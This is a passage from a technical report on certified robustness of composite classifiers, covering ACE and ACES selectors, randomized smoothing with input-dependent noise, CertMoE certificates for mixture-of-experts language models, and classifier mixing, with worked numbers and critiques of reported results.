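When radii are estimated by sampling, the composite has only an estimate of r(x′), which can fall below t even when the true radius is above it. The derivation covers only the true radius. The estimate also depends on the number of samples. If every noisy copy gets the same label, the estimate at a 0.1% error rate is 3.81σ with 100,000 copies but only 2.46σ with 1,000. With σ = 0.5, these are 1.91 and 1.23. If a designer set t = 1.5, measured the certificates with 100,000 copies and then ran the selector with 1,000 to save time, the composite would never use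 C.

Reusing the same random noise for every input makes the selector deterministic, but it doesn't restore the condition, because the share of noisy copies that get a given label can still jump when the input moves slightly. Defining F by the true radius does work if the sampling procedure returns a label only when the samples show, at a stated error rate, whether the true radius is above or below t. Apart from sampling errors, an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can then get only C's label or no label. If the procedure draws fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of submissions. At an error rate of 0.1% per submission, an attacker who submits 100 altered copies has up to a 10% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer.

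Some smoothing methods avoid sampling. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) measures changes to the input by the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, and its noise takes few enough values that the smoothed scores can be computed exactly. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2λ), where λ sets the width of the noise. The margin formula then gives a radius of λ times the margin, which meets the condition without any allowance for sampling error.

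## How does a certify-or-predict network choose, and what did it achieve?

Mueller and colleagues introduced the ACE architecture in *Certify or Predict*. It avoids the cascades' mistake because its proof covers the selector S as well as the certified model C. All its bounds are deterministic.

Its best-known result is for CIFAR-10 at a maximum-change radius of 2/255, where it reached 90.1% natural accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy on the 10,000 test images. About seven in ten of its correct answers therefore had no guarantee. Mueller and colleagues write that they were the first to combine such high natural accuracy with a non-trivial amount of certification, and that earlier methods lost a lot of natural accuracy to certify as much.

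### Two rules for choosing

Mueller and colleagues tried two kinds of selector. One is a separate network that takes the image and returns a single score, and it picks C if the score is above a threshold. By default, eth-sri's code gives this network the same architecture as C.

The other kind needs no extra network. It uses the entropy of C's output probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread over the labels:

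H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

With ten labels, the entropy H is 0 when C gives one label all the probability and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when it gives every label an equal share. The selector uses the certified model C if H is at most a threshold θ, and the accurate model K otherwise. The eth-sri instructions use 0.4 as an example threshold. If C gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally among the other nine labels, H is 0.31 and C classifies the input. If "ship" gets only 0.6, H is 1.55 and K classifies it.

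Entropy depends on both the top probability and how the rest is spread across the other labels. At θ = 0.4, C needs a top probability of about 93% to answer if the other nine labels share the rest equally, but only about 86% if one other label has all the rest, such as "dog" when the top label is "cat".

With either kind of selector, a designer can change the threshold after training. Moving it to send more images to C usually raises certified accuracy and lowers natural accuracy.

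### How each part is trained

The eth-sri instructions recommend training K and C in advance and the selector afterwards. Users train K against attacks.

C needs certified training. One option in the code is IBP training, which minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = κ · (loss on the unmodified image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores).

The worst-case scores combine the lower bound on the correct label's score with the upper bounds on the other scores. Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ to a chosen final value. The radius also grows gradually, because a network trained with the full radius from the start tends to learn very little.

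Another option is COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), which runs attacks inside the network as well as on the image. It encloses all the values a hidden layer could take in a simple region, searches that region for the worst point and trains the later layers on it. It then moves one layer deeper and repeats the process. Users can set how many layers to attack and how strongly to push each ReLU unit's input to stay on one side of zero. A ReLU whose input stays on one side is linear, so it adds no looseness to the bounds.

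*Robust and Accurate* describes the selection network's job as predicting how hard an image is to certify. The obvious training label is 1 if C labels the image correctly and certifies it at the chosen radius, and 0 otherwise. C has to be trained first because these labels depend on its outputs. A selector that learned them perfectly, and whose choices were provable, would match the ideal rule from the first section. But the labels come from images that C has trained on, and if C certifies a larger share of those than of new images, S will learn to select C too often.

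The instructions suggest starting the selection network, S, from C's weights. C's hidden layers already have tight bounds, so S is easy to verify at the start of training. Users can also retrain only the last layer of S. C and S then have identical earlier layers, so a verifier computes the bounds for those layers only once.

The entropy rule requires retraining C after the usual certified training, with an added entropy term that typically has a weight of 0.5. This term is meant to make entropy low on images that C can certify and high on the others, so that entropy is useful for routing. But the same network weights must then produce both good labels and good routing, and these aims can conflict.

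C can also work at a lower resolution than K. Shrinking an image doesn't weaken the proof if each new pixel is an average of old ones, because when no old pixel value changes by more than 2/255, their average can't either. This is useful for datasets with larger images, such as ImageNet, because certified networks are usually small.

### Proving that the selector doesn't switch

The selection network S is certified like any other network. A verifier computes a lower bound on its score over the whole ball, and if that bound is above the threshold, S provably picks C for every input in the ball. Proving that S always picks K adds no certificates, but it helps estimate accuracy under attack.

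The entropy rule needs an upper bound on H over the whole ball. One can be derived from interval bounds as follows, though this is not a description of the ACE code. Let y be the label that C returns. Interval bounds give a lower and an upper bound on each label's score. Suppose y is still the top label at the corner where its score is at its lower bound and every other label's score is at its upper bound. If H is at most θ at that corner, and θ is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, then H is at most θ throughout the ball.

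This works because an entropy below ln 2 means one label has more than half the probability. When y is that label, raising its score or lowering a rival's score never increases the entropy. Such changes can turn the corner into any other combination of scores within the bounds, so none has a higher entropy.

Certifying the entropy is much harder than certifying the label. The label is certified if y's lowest score exceeds every rival's highest score, but keeping H below 0.4 with nine equal rivals requires a gap of about 4.8. Suppose the bounds put y's score between 4 and 8 and each rival's between −3 and 1, and that on the actual image the scores are 6 and −1. H is 0.07 on the image, so S picks C, and C's label is certified because 4 is greater than 1. But in the worst case these bounds allow, with scores of 4 and 1, y has only 69% of the probability and H is 1.30. S might therefore switch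 to K somewhere in the ball, so the composite gets no certificate.

Zonotopes can resolve some of these cases. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so it captures how quantities move together. Suppose y's score is 6 + 2e and each rival's is −1 + 2e, with the same unknown e. The individual ranges are the same as before, but the difference between the scores is always 7, so H stays at 0.07 throughout the ball and S provably picks C. The eth-sri instructions use plain intervals for networks trained with IBP and zonotopes for networks trained with COLT, so the verifier uses the same kind of region as the training did.

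### Which rule works better

*Robust and Accurate* reports that a separate selection network performs much better than the entropy rule in the deterministic setting. The 4.8-point gap probably explains part of this. The selection network only has to keep one score above a threshold, and its training can focus on that, while the entropy rule has to keep C's top score far above all its other scores. The conflict between C's two aims during retraining may also contribute.

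*Robust and Accurate* found the opposite ranking for randomized smoothing, where the entropy rule did better. This fits the explanation, because smoothing doesn't require a bound on the entropy. It checks whether H is below θ on each noisy copy of the input and counts the votes.

The entropy rule also takes less computation, because a system that has to run C for its label needs very little extra to compute the entropy. A selection network has to process every image and needs its own bounds at certification.

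### How often an attack succeeds

Certified accuracy covers 27.5% of the images. Accuracy under attack estimates how well the composite does on all of them. Most have no certificate, and on those the result depends largely on how well K withstands attacks.

Users of the eth-sri code can run K on its own, run S and C together, and then combine the results image by image. To combine them, the code has to know which models an attacker can reach, meaning which models S might pick somewhere in the ball. It has two ways to decide this:

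- **Empirical reachability.** A model counts as reachable if S picks it on the original image or if an attack on S finds an altered image that S sends to it.
- **Certified reachability.** A model counts as reachable unless the bounds on S rule it out.

An image counts as withstanding an attack only if every reachable model withstands the attack. Certified reachability never gives a higher figure than reachability found by attack, because the bounds can't rule out a model that an attack has already reached.

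In a made-up example with 100 images, S provably picks C throughout the ball on 30, and C withstands the attack on 29 of these. On another 20, attacks on S fail to make it pick K, but there is no proof that every attack would fail. C withstands the attack on 18 of these, and both C and K withstand it on 12. On the last 50, attacks can make S pick either model, and both models withstand the attack on 25. Empirical reachability gives 29 + 18 + 25 = 72%, and certified reachability gives 29 + 12 + 25 = 66%.

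The true figure is probably higher because the alteration that makes S choose a model may differ from the one that fools that model (see the second section). If no single altered image does both for 8 of the 25 lost images in the last group, the composite withstands attack on at least 80% of all images.

Both estimates are approximate lower bounds, as eth-sri calls them, because attacks can also miss weaknesses. If the attack on S misses a way to reach K, empirical reachability wrongly counts an image as safe. Certified reachability avoids this mistake, but it still relies on attacks to test whether C and K can be fooled. An estimate based on failed attacks can therefore be too high as well as too low. Certified accuracy doesn't have this problem because it involves no attacks.

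### Is the gain still there in 2026?

Certified training has improved since 2021, so ACE should now face stronger competition. The minimum standard is the coin-flip line from the second section, which shows the results of choosing randomly between an accurate network and a certified one, regardless of the image.

For the accurate network, take the standard CIFAR-10 network from Mao and colleagues, with 91.27% natural accuracy and no certificates. To bring its natural accuracy down to 90.1%, the coin can use a certified network on only a small share of the images:

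| Certified network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Share of images sent to it | Coin's certified accuracy at 90.1% natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos | 81.96% | 64.11% | 12.6% | 8.1% |

ACE's certified accuracy of 27.5% is more than three times what random routing achieves with either certified network at the same natural accuracy. When random routing matches ACE's certified accuracy instead, its natural accuracy is 86.2% with Melis and colleagues' network and 87.3% with the other, about three to four percentage points below ACE's. So ACE, though five years old, still beats random routing between current certified networks and this standard one.

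But the result depends heavily on the accurate network. The standard one here is a seven-layer network of ordinary size, and 91.27% is not high for CIFAR-10. Large networks pretrained on other image collections do much better, some of them above 98%. A more accurate K lets the coin use the certified network more often and still have 90.1% natural accuracy:

| K's natural accuracy | Coin with Melis and colleagues' network | Coin with Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's network |
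|---|---|---|
| 91.27% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 95% | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| 97% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| 99% | 29.3% | 33.5% |

At ACE's natural accuracy, choosing between K and a certified network by coin flip gives higher certified accuracy than ACE's 27.5% once K's natural accuracy reaches 96.2% with Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's network, or 98.1% with Melis and colleagues'. If K's natural accuracy is 99%, the coin flip would exceed ACE's certified accuracy with either network, with K and the certified network both taken off the shelf.

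That comparison is unfair because it gives the coin a better K than ACE had. With the better K, ACE's certified accuracy would still be 27.5%, since its certificates don't depend on K, and its natural accuracy would almost certainly rise. With a 99% accurate K and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's certified network, a coin that certifies 27.5% has 91.7% natural accuracy, so the upgraded ACE would have to exceed 91.7% to beat the coin.

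ACE would probably stay ahead of the coin with the new K. It made errors on 9.9% of the images, some caused by C and the rest by the old K. The new K would make errors on at most 1% of the images, so ACE would stay ahead if the old K caused at least 2.6 of the 9.9 points. That seems likely, because ACE's natural accuracy is far above that of any certified network here, so K must have answered a large share of the images. This is an estimate that only an experiment could confirm.

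### Could a single network do as well?

Choosing between the two models by coin flip is a weak baseline, and a single network trained to balance natural and certified accuracy is a stronger one. ACE's claim of a large lead in 2021 rested on comparisons with other methods as originally trained. Mao and colleagues found that such comparisons are often unreliable, because papers used different training schedules and verifiers and didn't tune their settings properly. Part of ACE's lead may therefore have come from poorly trained baselines. ACE's own certified network may have had the same problems, so better tuning could improve both ACE and the methods it was compared with.

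A method that can trade between natural and certified accuracy is also hard to judge from a single pair of numbers. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore tuned several certified training methods automatically and compared their full curves of natural against certified accuracy. On such a plot, ACE's result is one point near the end with high natural accuracy, where most certified training papers give no results. Kaulen et al.'s network with 81.96% natural accuracy is at the other end. The question is how much a single network's certified accuracy falls as its natural accuracy rises from there to ACE's level.

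Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, explored this end of the curve by training seven-layer networks with many values of κ, the weight on ordinary loss. Their method, ACERT, finds a separate radius for each training image at each step. It searches for the largest radius, up to a fixed limit, at which interval bounds can still certify the image, and trains at that radius. The search usually takes two to four iterations. Images that are hard to certify get a small radius, so the network doesn't lose accuracy trying to certify them at a large one. ACE's selector also treats easy and hard images differently, but ACERT does this during training and needs only one network at inference.

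At 75% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the limit, compared with 9% for ordinary IBP training. At 38% natural accuracy on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 14% and 7%. ACERT's curves also came close to the natural accuracy of a normally trained network, while those of ordinary IBP training didn't. So single networks can now reach the region that ACE reached first.

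It isn't clear that they certify as many images at that accuracy. Nurlanov and colleagues report the average radius, which can be fairly high even if few images are certified at 2/255. They also verified their networks with only interval bounds, and a slower verifier might certify more. A direct test would be to tune a single network to 90.1% natural accuracy and verify it at 2/255 with a strong verifier. If it certified more than 27.5% of the images, it would outperform the original ACE at that accuracy.

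ACE also raises the certified accuracy that a single network must beat at other levels of natural accuracy. A designer who wants 85% natural accuracy can choose randomly between ACE and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's network and expect 50.4% certified accuracy, compared with 43.2% if the standard network replaces ACE. A single network with 85% natural accuracy is therefore only worth using if its certified accuracy exceeds 50.4%.

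Nobody seems to have published an ACE with current components. ACE's first author, Mark Niklas Müller, lists publications through 2026, but they include only one later composite classifier, the smoothed version in *Robust and Accurate*. His more recent papers are mostly about language models and coding agents.

A modern version could use Melis and colleagues' network, which correctly certifies 65.08% of images, as C. The selector would then have to provably pick C on only 42% of those images to match the original's 27.5%. How much closer it could get to 65.08% would depend on how often the selector can be proved not to switch away from C.

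## Can the selector itself be certified by random noise, and can it choose among many models?

ACES, the composite in *Robust and Accurate*, certifies its selector with a vote over noisy copies of the image instead of with interval bounds. It smooths both the selector S and the certified model C, and runs the accurate model K once on the input image without added noise.

This removes ACE's main obstacle, because smoothing needs no bounds on the entropy. Each noisy copy votes for C if its entropy is at most the threshold θ, and for K otherwise. S's certified radius then follows from its vote share in the usual way.

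ACES takes logarithms to the base of the number of labels, so its entropies run from 0 to 1, unlike those in the previous section. With ImageNet's thousand labels, θ = 0.1 is quite strict. If C splits its probability evenly between two labels, the entropy is 0.1003, just above θ, so that copy votes for K.

### How ACES issues a certificate

The procedure runs the test for a smoothed classifier twice, once for S and once for C:

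1. Draw 100 noisy copies for each of them. Record which model S picks most often and which label C returns most often.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies for each and count how often S and C repeat those answers. The first batch can't serve here, because it chose the answers and would make them look more stable than they are.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound on each true vote share, p_S for the selector and p_C for the certified model. Each bound may be wrong with probability 0.05%, so both hold with probability at least 99.9%.
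4. If S picked C and both bounds are above one half, return C's label with radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the smaller bound.
5. If S picked K and p_S is at least one half, return K's label with radius zero.
6. In all other cases, return C's label with radius zero if C's vote is clear and K gives the same label. If not, return no label.

The sixth step covers two situations. In the first, S's vote is too close to call, meaning that with 100,000 copies the winner has fewer than about 50,520 votes. The composite's true output is then either C's label or K's, so if the two agree, that label is right whichever model S would pick under exact probabilities. In the second, S clearly picks C, but no label wins more than half of C's votes. ACES then returns no label, even though K could always supply one, because the composite's output at such an image is C's majority label, which the samples failed to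 establish.

A designer can change θ without running the networks again, because the entropy of every noisy copy is already saved. Certifying 500 ImageNet images for more than 100 values of θ took about 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or roughly 170 seconds per image. However, θ must be the same for all images, because picking the θ that gives the largest radius for each image would in effect add a second, uncertified selector.

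### ACES on ImageNet

In the main ImageNet experiment, C is a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) smoothed with σ = 0.5, and K is a larger network, EfficientNet-B7. The table gives percentages for four thresholds at a Euclidean radius of 1.0. The last column shows the expected certified accuracy of a random choice between K and C that has the same natural accuracy.

| θ | Natural accuracy | Certified selection rate | Certified accuracy | Coin's certified accuracy |
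|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 39.2 | 23.5 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 100 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

The first and last rows are K alone and C alone, so the coin matches them by construction. In the rows between, ACES does far better than the coin. With only 500 test images, a figure like 28.2% has a margin of error of about four points either way, but ACES leads the coin by more than 22 points at θ = 0.1.

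At θ = 0.1, S provably picks C throughout the ball on 159 images, and C is right and certified on 141 of them (89%), compared with 211 of all 500 images (42%). Low entropy is therefore a good sign that C can certify an image. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 gains 141 certified images and loses 17 correct answers. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 55 and loses 56, and raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 gains 15 and loses 58. Most of the benefit therefore comes at low thresholds, where K still answers most of the images.

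The selector's own stability also limits the result. At θ = 0.1, the procedure certifies that S picks C on 45.0% of the unperturbed images, but it certifies that choice out to radius 1.0 on only 31.8%.

A single smoothed network with less noise is a fair baseline for ACES. With σ = 0.25, such a network has 68.8% natural accuracy, the same as ACES at θ = 0.3. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 49.0%, against 44.4% for ACES, and it falls behind only at larger radii. When ACES also uses σ = 0.25, with a certified model trained by a better method, it beats the single network on both measures, with 71.2% natural accuracy and 52.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. ACES's advantage at small radii is therefore much smaller than the coin comparison suggests, and part of it comes from the better training.

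On CIFAR-10, *Robust and Accurate* reports a version of ACES with 97.4% natural accuracy and 29.4% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. ACE had 90.1% natural accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy at a maximum-change radius of 2/255. The two can be compared directly because a Euclidean ball of radius 0.435 is already large enough to contain that maximum-change ball. The higher natural accuracy of ACES owes a lot to K, a pretrained network that classifies 99.0% of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy was measured on 500 images, so it is level with ACE's rather than clearly above it. But choosing at random between K and the certified network of Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos would certify only about 6% of images at 97.4% natural accuracy. The smoothed composite certifies far more, provided one accepts certificates that may fail with a probability of 0.1%.

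### Noise that depends on the input

ACES uses the same noise level for every image, and its results depend on that level. The table gives results for three noise levels, each with a threshold that keeps natural accuracy close to 80%.

| σ | Natural accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80.4 | 41.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 0 |
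| 1.0 | 81.8 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 13.2 |

Low noise leaves the image easier to recognise but limits the certified radius, because even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. No single σ does well at all three radii. Sun and colleagues found that the σ giving the largest certified radius varies widely across CIFAR-10 test images.

One remedy, trying several noise levels on each image and keeping the one with the largest radius, is unsound. Suppose that at an image x the best choice is σ = 0.5, which gives "ship" with a radius of 0.6. At a neighbour x′, 0.3 away, the best choice may be σ = 0.25, which gives "truck" with a radius of 0.5. Each certificate is true, but only for its own smoothed classifier. The system that switches between them changes its label inside a ball it had certified, just as the cascades did.

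Dual Randomized Smoothing lets the noise level σ(x) vary with the input x but requires a proof that it is constant near x. If σ is constant at every point closer to x than R_σ, and the classifier smoothed with noise level σ(x) has a certified radius of R_C at x, then the system's certified radius at x is min(R_σ, R_C). This theorem, by Sun and colleagues, is the smaller-radius rule from the second section.

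The ICLR conference version also allowed changes exactly as large as the smaller radius. Sun and colleagues later excluded them, which is right because the vote may tie at that distance.

Súkeník and colleagues had found that the standard proof, which is based on the worst possible base classifier, allows the noise to vary very little with the input. Sun and colleagues attribute their greater freedom to vary the noise to a different proof, which uses the fact that σΦ⁻¹(p) can't change faster than the input. But this freedom seems to come mostly from keeping σ locally constant. When σ is the same at x and x′, the standard proof also works, because it depends only on the noise around those two points.

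### How the system learns which noise to use

The component that chooses the noise level is itself a smoothed classifier, with noise levels as labels instead of object classes. The labels are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10, and 0.5 and 1.0 for ImageNet. This component is a selector as this report uses the term, and its certified radius is R_σ.

The estimator's own noise level is fixed at 1.0, the largest value it can choose for an image. With 10,000 noisy copies, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 3.2 times the noise level, so an estimator with noise of 0.25 could not have a radius above about 0.8, and the whole system would have the same limit. But the estimator must then judge every image with heavy noise added, even one that it should send to the lowest level.

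To train it, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every candidate level and record the radii. They don't simply label the image with the best level, because some mistakes cost much more than others. In their example, one image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Choosing wrongly loses the first image's certificate and barely affects the second. So the training target for level i is a share,

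exp(R_i) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2) + exp(R_3)),

where R_i is the radius at that level. The first image gets target shares of about 14%, 71% and 14%, and the second gets 32%, 36% and 32%.

A second training term penalises the estimator when its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image. The estimator then picks the best level less often, but its votes are more lopsided and R_σ is larger. The system's radius is the smaller of two radii, so a slightly worse level chosen by a large majority often gives a larger radius than the best level chosen by a narrow one.

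Finally, Sun and colleagues retrain the classifier on images with the noise the estimator assigns. For CIFAR-10, the whole process took about 19.5 hours on one graphics card. For ImageNet, certifying the training images at each level took 42 hours on 128 cards, or about 5,400 card-hours.

### Two earlier ways to vary the noise

Sun and colleagues describe Jeong and Shin's multi-scale method as a cascade of noise levels that uses the largest level at which it can certify the image. Its proof also relies on the limit on how fast smoothed votes can change, the property that made the repaired cascade in the third section sound. However, the largest noise level doesn't always give the largest certified radius. If an image has a radius of 0.3 at σ = 1.0 and 1.2 at σ = 0.5, the method stops at σ = 1.0 and certifies only the radius of 0.3.

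Other methods, including one by Alfarra and colleagues, choose a good σ for each image and store a region around the image in memory. Any later input in that region gets the same σ, so the noise is locally constant by construction. But the prediction for an image can then depend on which images came before it, and the system can't process images in parallel. A certified estimator needs no memory, so the order of the images doesn't matter.

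### What Dual Randomized Smoothing achieved

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at five Euclidean radii. The fixed-noise rows use an existing classifier that cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then labels the result. The untuned system uses the same classifier, and the multi-scale row includes fine-tuning of the diffusion model.

| Dataset | Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
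|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-scale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 21.33 | 11.40 | 5.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual smoothing, untuned | 68.34 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 7.62 | 3.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 24.68 | 12.46 | 6.65 |
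| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet | Multi-scale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet | Dual smoothing, untuned | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet | Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the multi-scale method. They report relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 (about 6, 6 and 3 percentage points), and of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The multi-scale method is better at radius 0 on both datasets, and at radius 2.0 on ImageNet it certifies 25.2%, against 17.0% for theirs.

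On ImageNet, the existing classifier with fixed noise of σ = 0.5 beats the fine-tuned system at every radius in the table up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 beats it at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, fixed noise of σ = 0.5 wins at every reported radius up to 1.25. The system's advantage is that it covers the whole range of radii with one set of certificates, which neither fixed level does. Fixed noise is the better choice for someone who knows which radius matters.

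On ImageNet, a coin that picks σ = 1.0 for 65% of the images and σ = 0.5 for the rest matches the untuned system's 15.6% at radius 2.0. It certifies about 43% at radius 1.0 and 31% at radius 1.5, more than the untuned system does. The untuned system leads by 67.8% to 62.4% at radius 0 and by one point at radius 0.5. So without fine-tuning, routing by the estimator is hardly better than routing at random. The fine-tuned system beats this coin at every radius in the table, but the coin's classifiers were not fine-tuned. The ImageNet results include no fine-tuned fixed-noise classifier, so the gains from tuning and routing are hard to separate.

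The added computation time is moderate. On one graphics card, with 10,000 noisy copies, certifying an image took 22.58 seconds on average, about 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for fixed noise. The multi-scale method averaged 20.21 seconds, but took 42.21 seconds for an image that went through all three levels.

### Does a larger choice help?

The same argument covers a choice among several models, as described in the second section. Sun and colleagues tested this by using the estimator to route inputs between two expert models, one for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. Replacing both experts with stronger ones improved the routed system's results. Adding an expert requires retraining only the router.

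With a perfect router, extra options could never reduce accuracy, since the router could ignore them. A real one behaves differently. Sun and colleagues varied the set of noise levels on CIFAR-10 while keeping the classifier fixed:

| Noise levels available | Certified at radius 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 | 63.52 | 48.42 | 25.90 | 0 |
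| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 55.25 | 41.28 | 19.85 | 3.54 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 50.17 | 35.03 | 15.73 | 3.01 |

Adding 0.75 to the three standard noise levels lowered certified accuracy at every reported radius. Even the two-level system certifies only 48.42% at radius 0.5, less than either of its levels achieves alone (57.02% and 49.46%). This is probably because each added level creates new boundaries between regions with different noise, and an image near a boundary has a small R_σ no matter how stable its label is. Neighbouring levels such as 0.75 and 1.0 are also hard to tell apart and often give similar radii, so letting the system choose between them adds boundaries with little benefit.

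ACES fits the same scheme, as a router that chooses between a classifier with noise and a model with no noise and no certificate. The two designs could be combined, with several certified models for different radii and one accurate model for images that none of them can certify. The sets of noise levels that Sun and colleagues report don't include a noise-free model, so it is unclear whether a router could handle one without losing more certificates than it gains.

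### Routing inside a language model

The mixture-of-experts models of the second section choose among far more options. One of those that Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen1.5-MoE, has 24 routed layers, and in each of them a router sends every token to 4 of 60 experts. Their method, CertMoE, certifies a text in stages:

1. It runs the model on many copies of the text, each with 20% of the words masked at random, and counts which experts each layer uses.
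2. For each layer it forms a pool of the most used experts, such as 12 of the 60. It then tests whether the usual experts lead those outside the pool by enough that a given number of changed words couldn't bring an outsider in.
3. It builds a restricted network, whose routers can only choose experts from the pools, and certifies that network's majority vote over masked copies.
4. The text's radius, counted in changed words, is the smallest of the radii from all layers and from the restricted network.

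The total permitted error is 10%, split equally between routing and the restricted network. The procedure takes roughly twice as long as ordinary smoothing. A pool is necessary in practice, because when Wang and colleagues required exactly the same experts, no text received a certificate.

CertMoE was compared with two smoothing methods that ignore routing. RanMASK masks words and takes a vote, and SelfDenoise has a language model fill in the masked words first. Three standard attacks tested the certificates, each allowed to change as many words as the certificate covered. The table shows the results for RanMASK on 100 film-review sentences from SST-2.

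| Model | RanMASK: certificates | Broken | With CertMoE: certificates | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 31 | 64 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89 | 35 | 44 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94 | 34 | 38 | 0 |

The main claim, that violations fall from more than 30% to 0, holds only in some settings. With RanMASK on SST-2, it holds only for Phi. On AGNews, a dataset of news items in four topics, CertMoE barely reduced SelfDenoise's violation rate on the Qwen model, from 17.86% to 17.28%. Finding no violations in 38 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

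### What the broken certificates show

Routing can't break a sound smoothing certificate, so the second section left open why so many certificates failed. Wang and colleagues count a violation only when the smoothed predictor changes its label, so attacks on the model without its smoothing can't explain the failures.

The masking rate is enough to show that the certificates are at fault. In one of the case studies, replacing "poem" with "anthology" in "it is like a poem" broke RanMASK's certificate. Counting the full stop, the text has six words and each copy keeps four, so the changed word is hidden in only a third of the copies. Those copies are the same before and after the attack, so the model gives the same answers on them, with or without routing. In the other two thirds, the model receives a word that the certifier never tried, and it can return any label. The original label is therefore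 guaranteed at most a third of the votes, which is not a majority. For longer texts, the guaranteed share falls to about a fifth.

At this masking rate, then, no certificate that holds for every base model can cover even one changed word. Wang and colleagues obtain certificates because their condition includes a factor γ, the chance that the model gives a particular label when it sees a changed word. With y's share of the votes as π_y, the largest rival's share as π_j, and Δ as the share of copies that contain a changed word, the condition is

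π_y − π_j > 2γΔ.

The true γ depends on which word the attacker inserts, so a proof has to allow for γ = 1. For the poem sentence, the right-hand side is then 1.33, while the left-hand side can't exceed 1. CertMoE instead follows earlier work and estimates γ by sampling, which can't account for words that weren't sampled. The routing condition has a similar factor with the same weakness. CertMoE's certificates are therefore estimates too, even when no attack breaks them.

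The experiments on pool size support the same conclusion. On SST-2 with the Qwen model, a pool of 12 experts gave 6% broken certificates, and pools of 24, 36 and 48 gave 45%, 48% and 41%, the last three all higher than RanMASK's 33% without any routing check. In a sound procedure, pool size could change how many texts get certificates, but the share of false certificates would have to stay within the permitted error at any size.

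Sampling errors probably add to the count, because each prediction is a vote over only 100 masked copies. If the correct label's true share is 55%, it gets fewer than half of the votes about 13% of the time, and an attack that tries many altered texts has many chances to hit such a case.

CertMoE seems to filter out bad certificates. For the Qwen model in the table, it removed 30 certificates, and the number of broken ones fell by 27. For Phi, however, it removed 22 that no attack had broken. Some of the improvement may come simply from taking the smallest of many radii, since an attacker who may change fewer words succeeds less often. Wang and colleagues don't report average radii, which would show how large this effect is. They also didn't test an ordinary language model without routing. If RanMASK's certificates failed as often on such a model, routing could not be the cause of the failures.

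A sound certificate is possible, but it needs much heavier masking. If 18 words of a 20-word text are masked, one changed word is visible in 10% of the masked copies, and at least one of three changed words is visible in about 28%. With γ = 1 and two labels, the winning label would need more than 60% of the votes to be safe against one change and more than 78% to be safe against three. The certificate would also hold for a routed model, but the model would have to classify each masked copy of a review from only two words.

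## What is guaranteed when the two models' outputs are blended instead of chosen between?

A blended composite averages both models' output probabilities, so it has no separate selector whose stability needs a proof. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, give label i the probability

F_i(x) = (1 − a)·K_i(x) + a·C_i(x),

where K_i and C_i are the probabilities that the accurate model K and the certified model C give to that label, and a is the mixing weight. The composite returns the label with the highest blended probability. Neither model needs retraining, and a designer can change a at any time.

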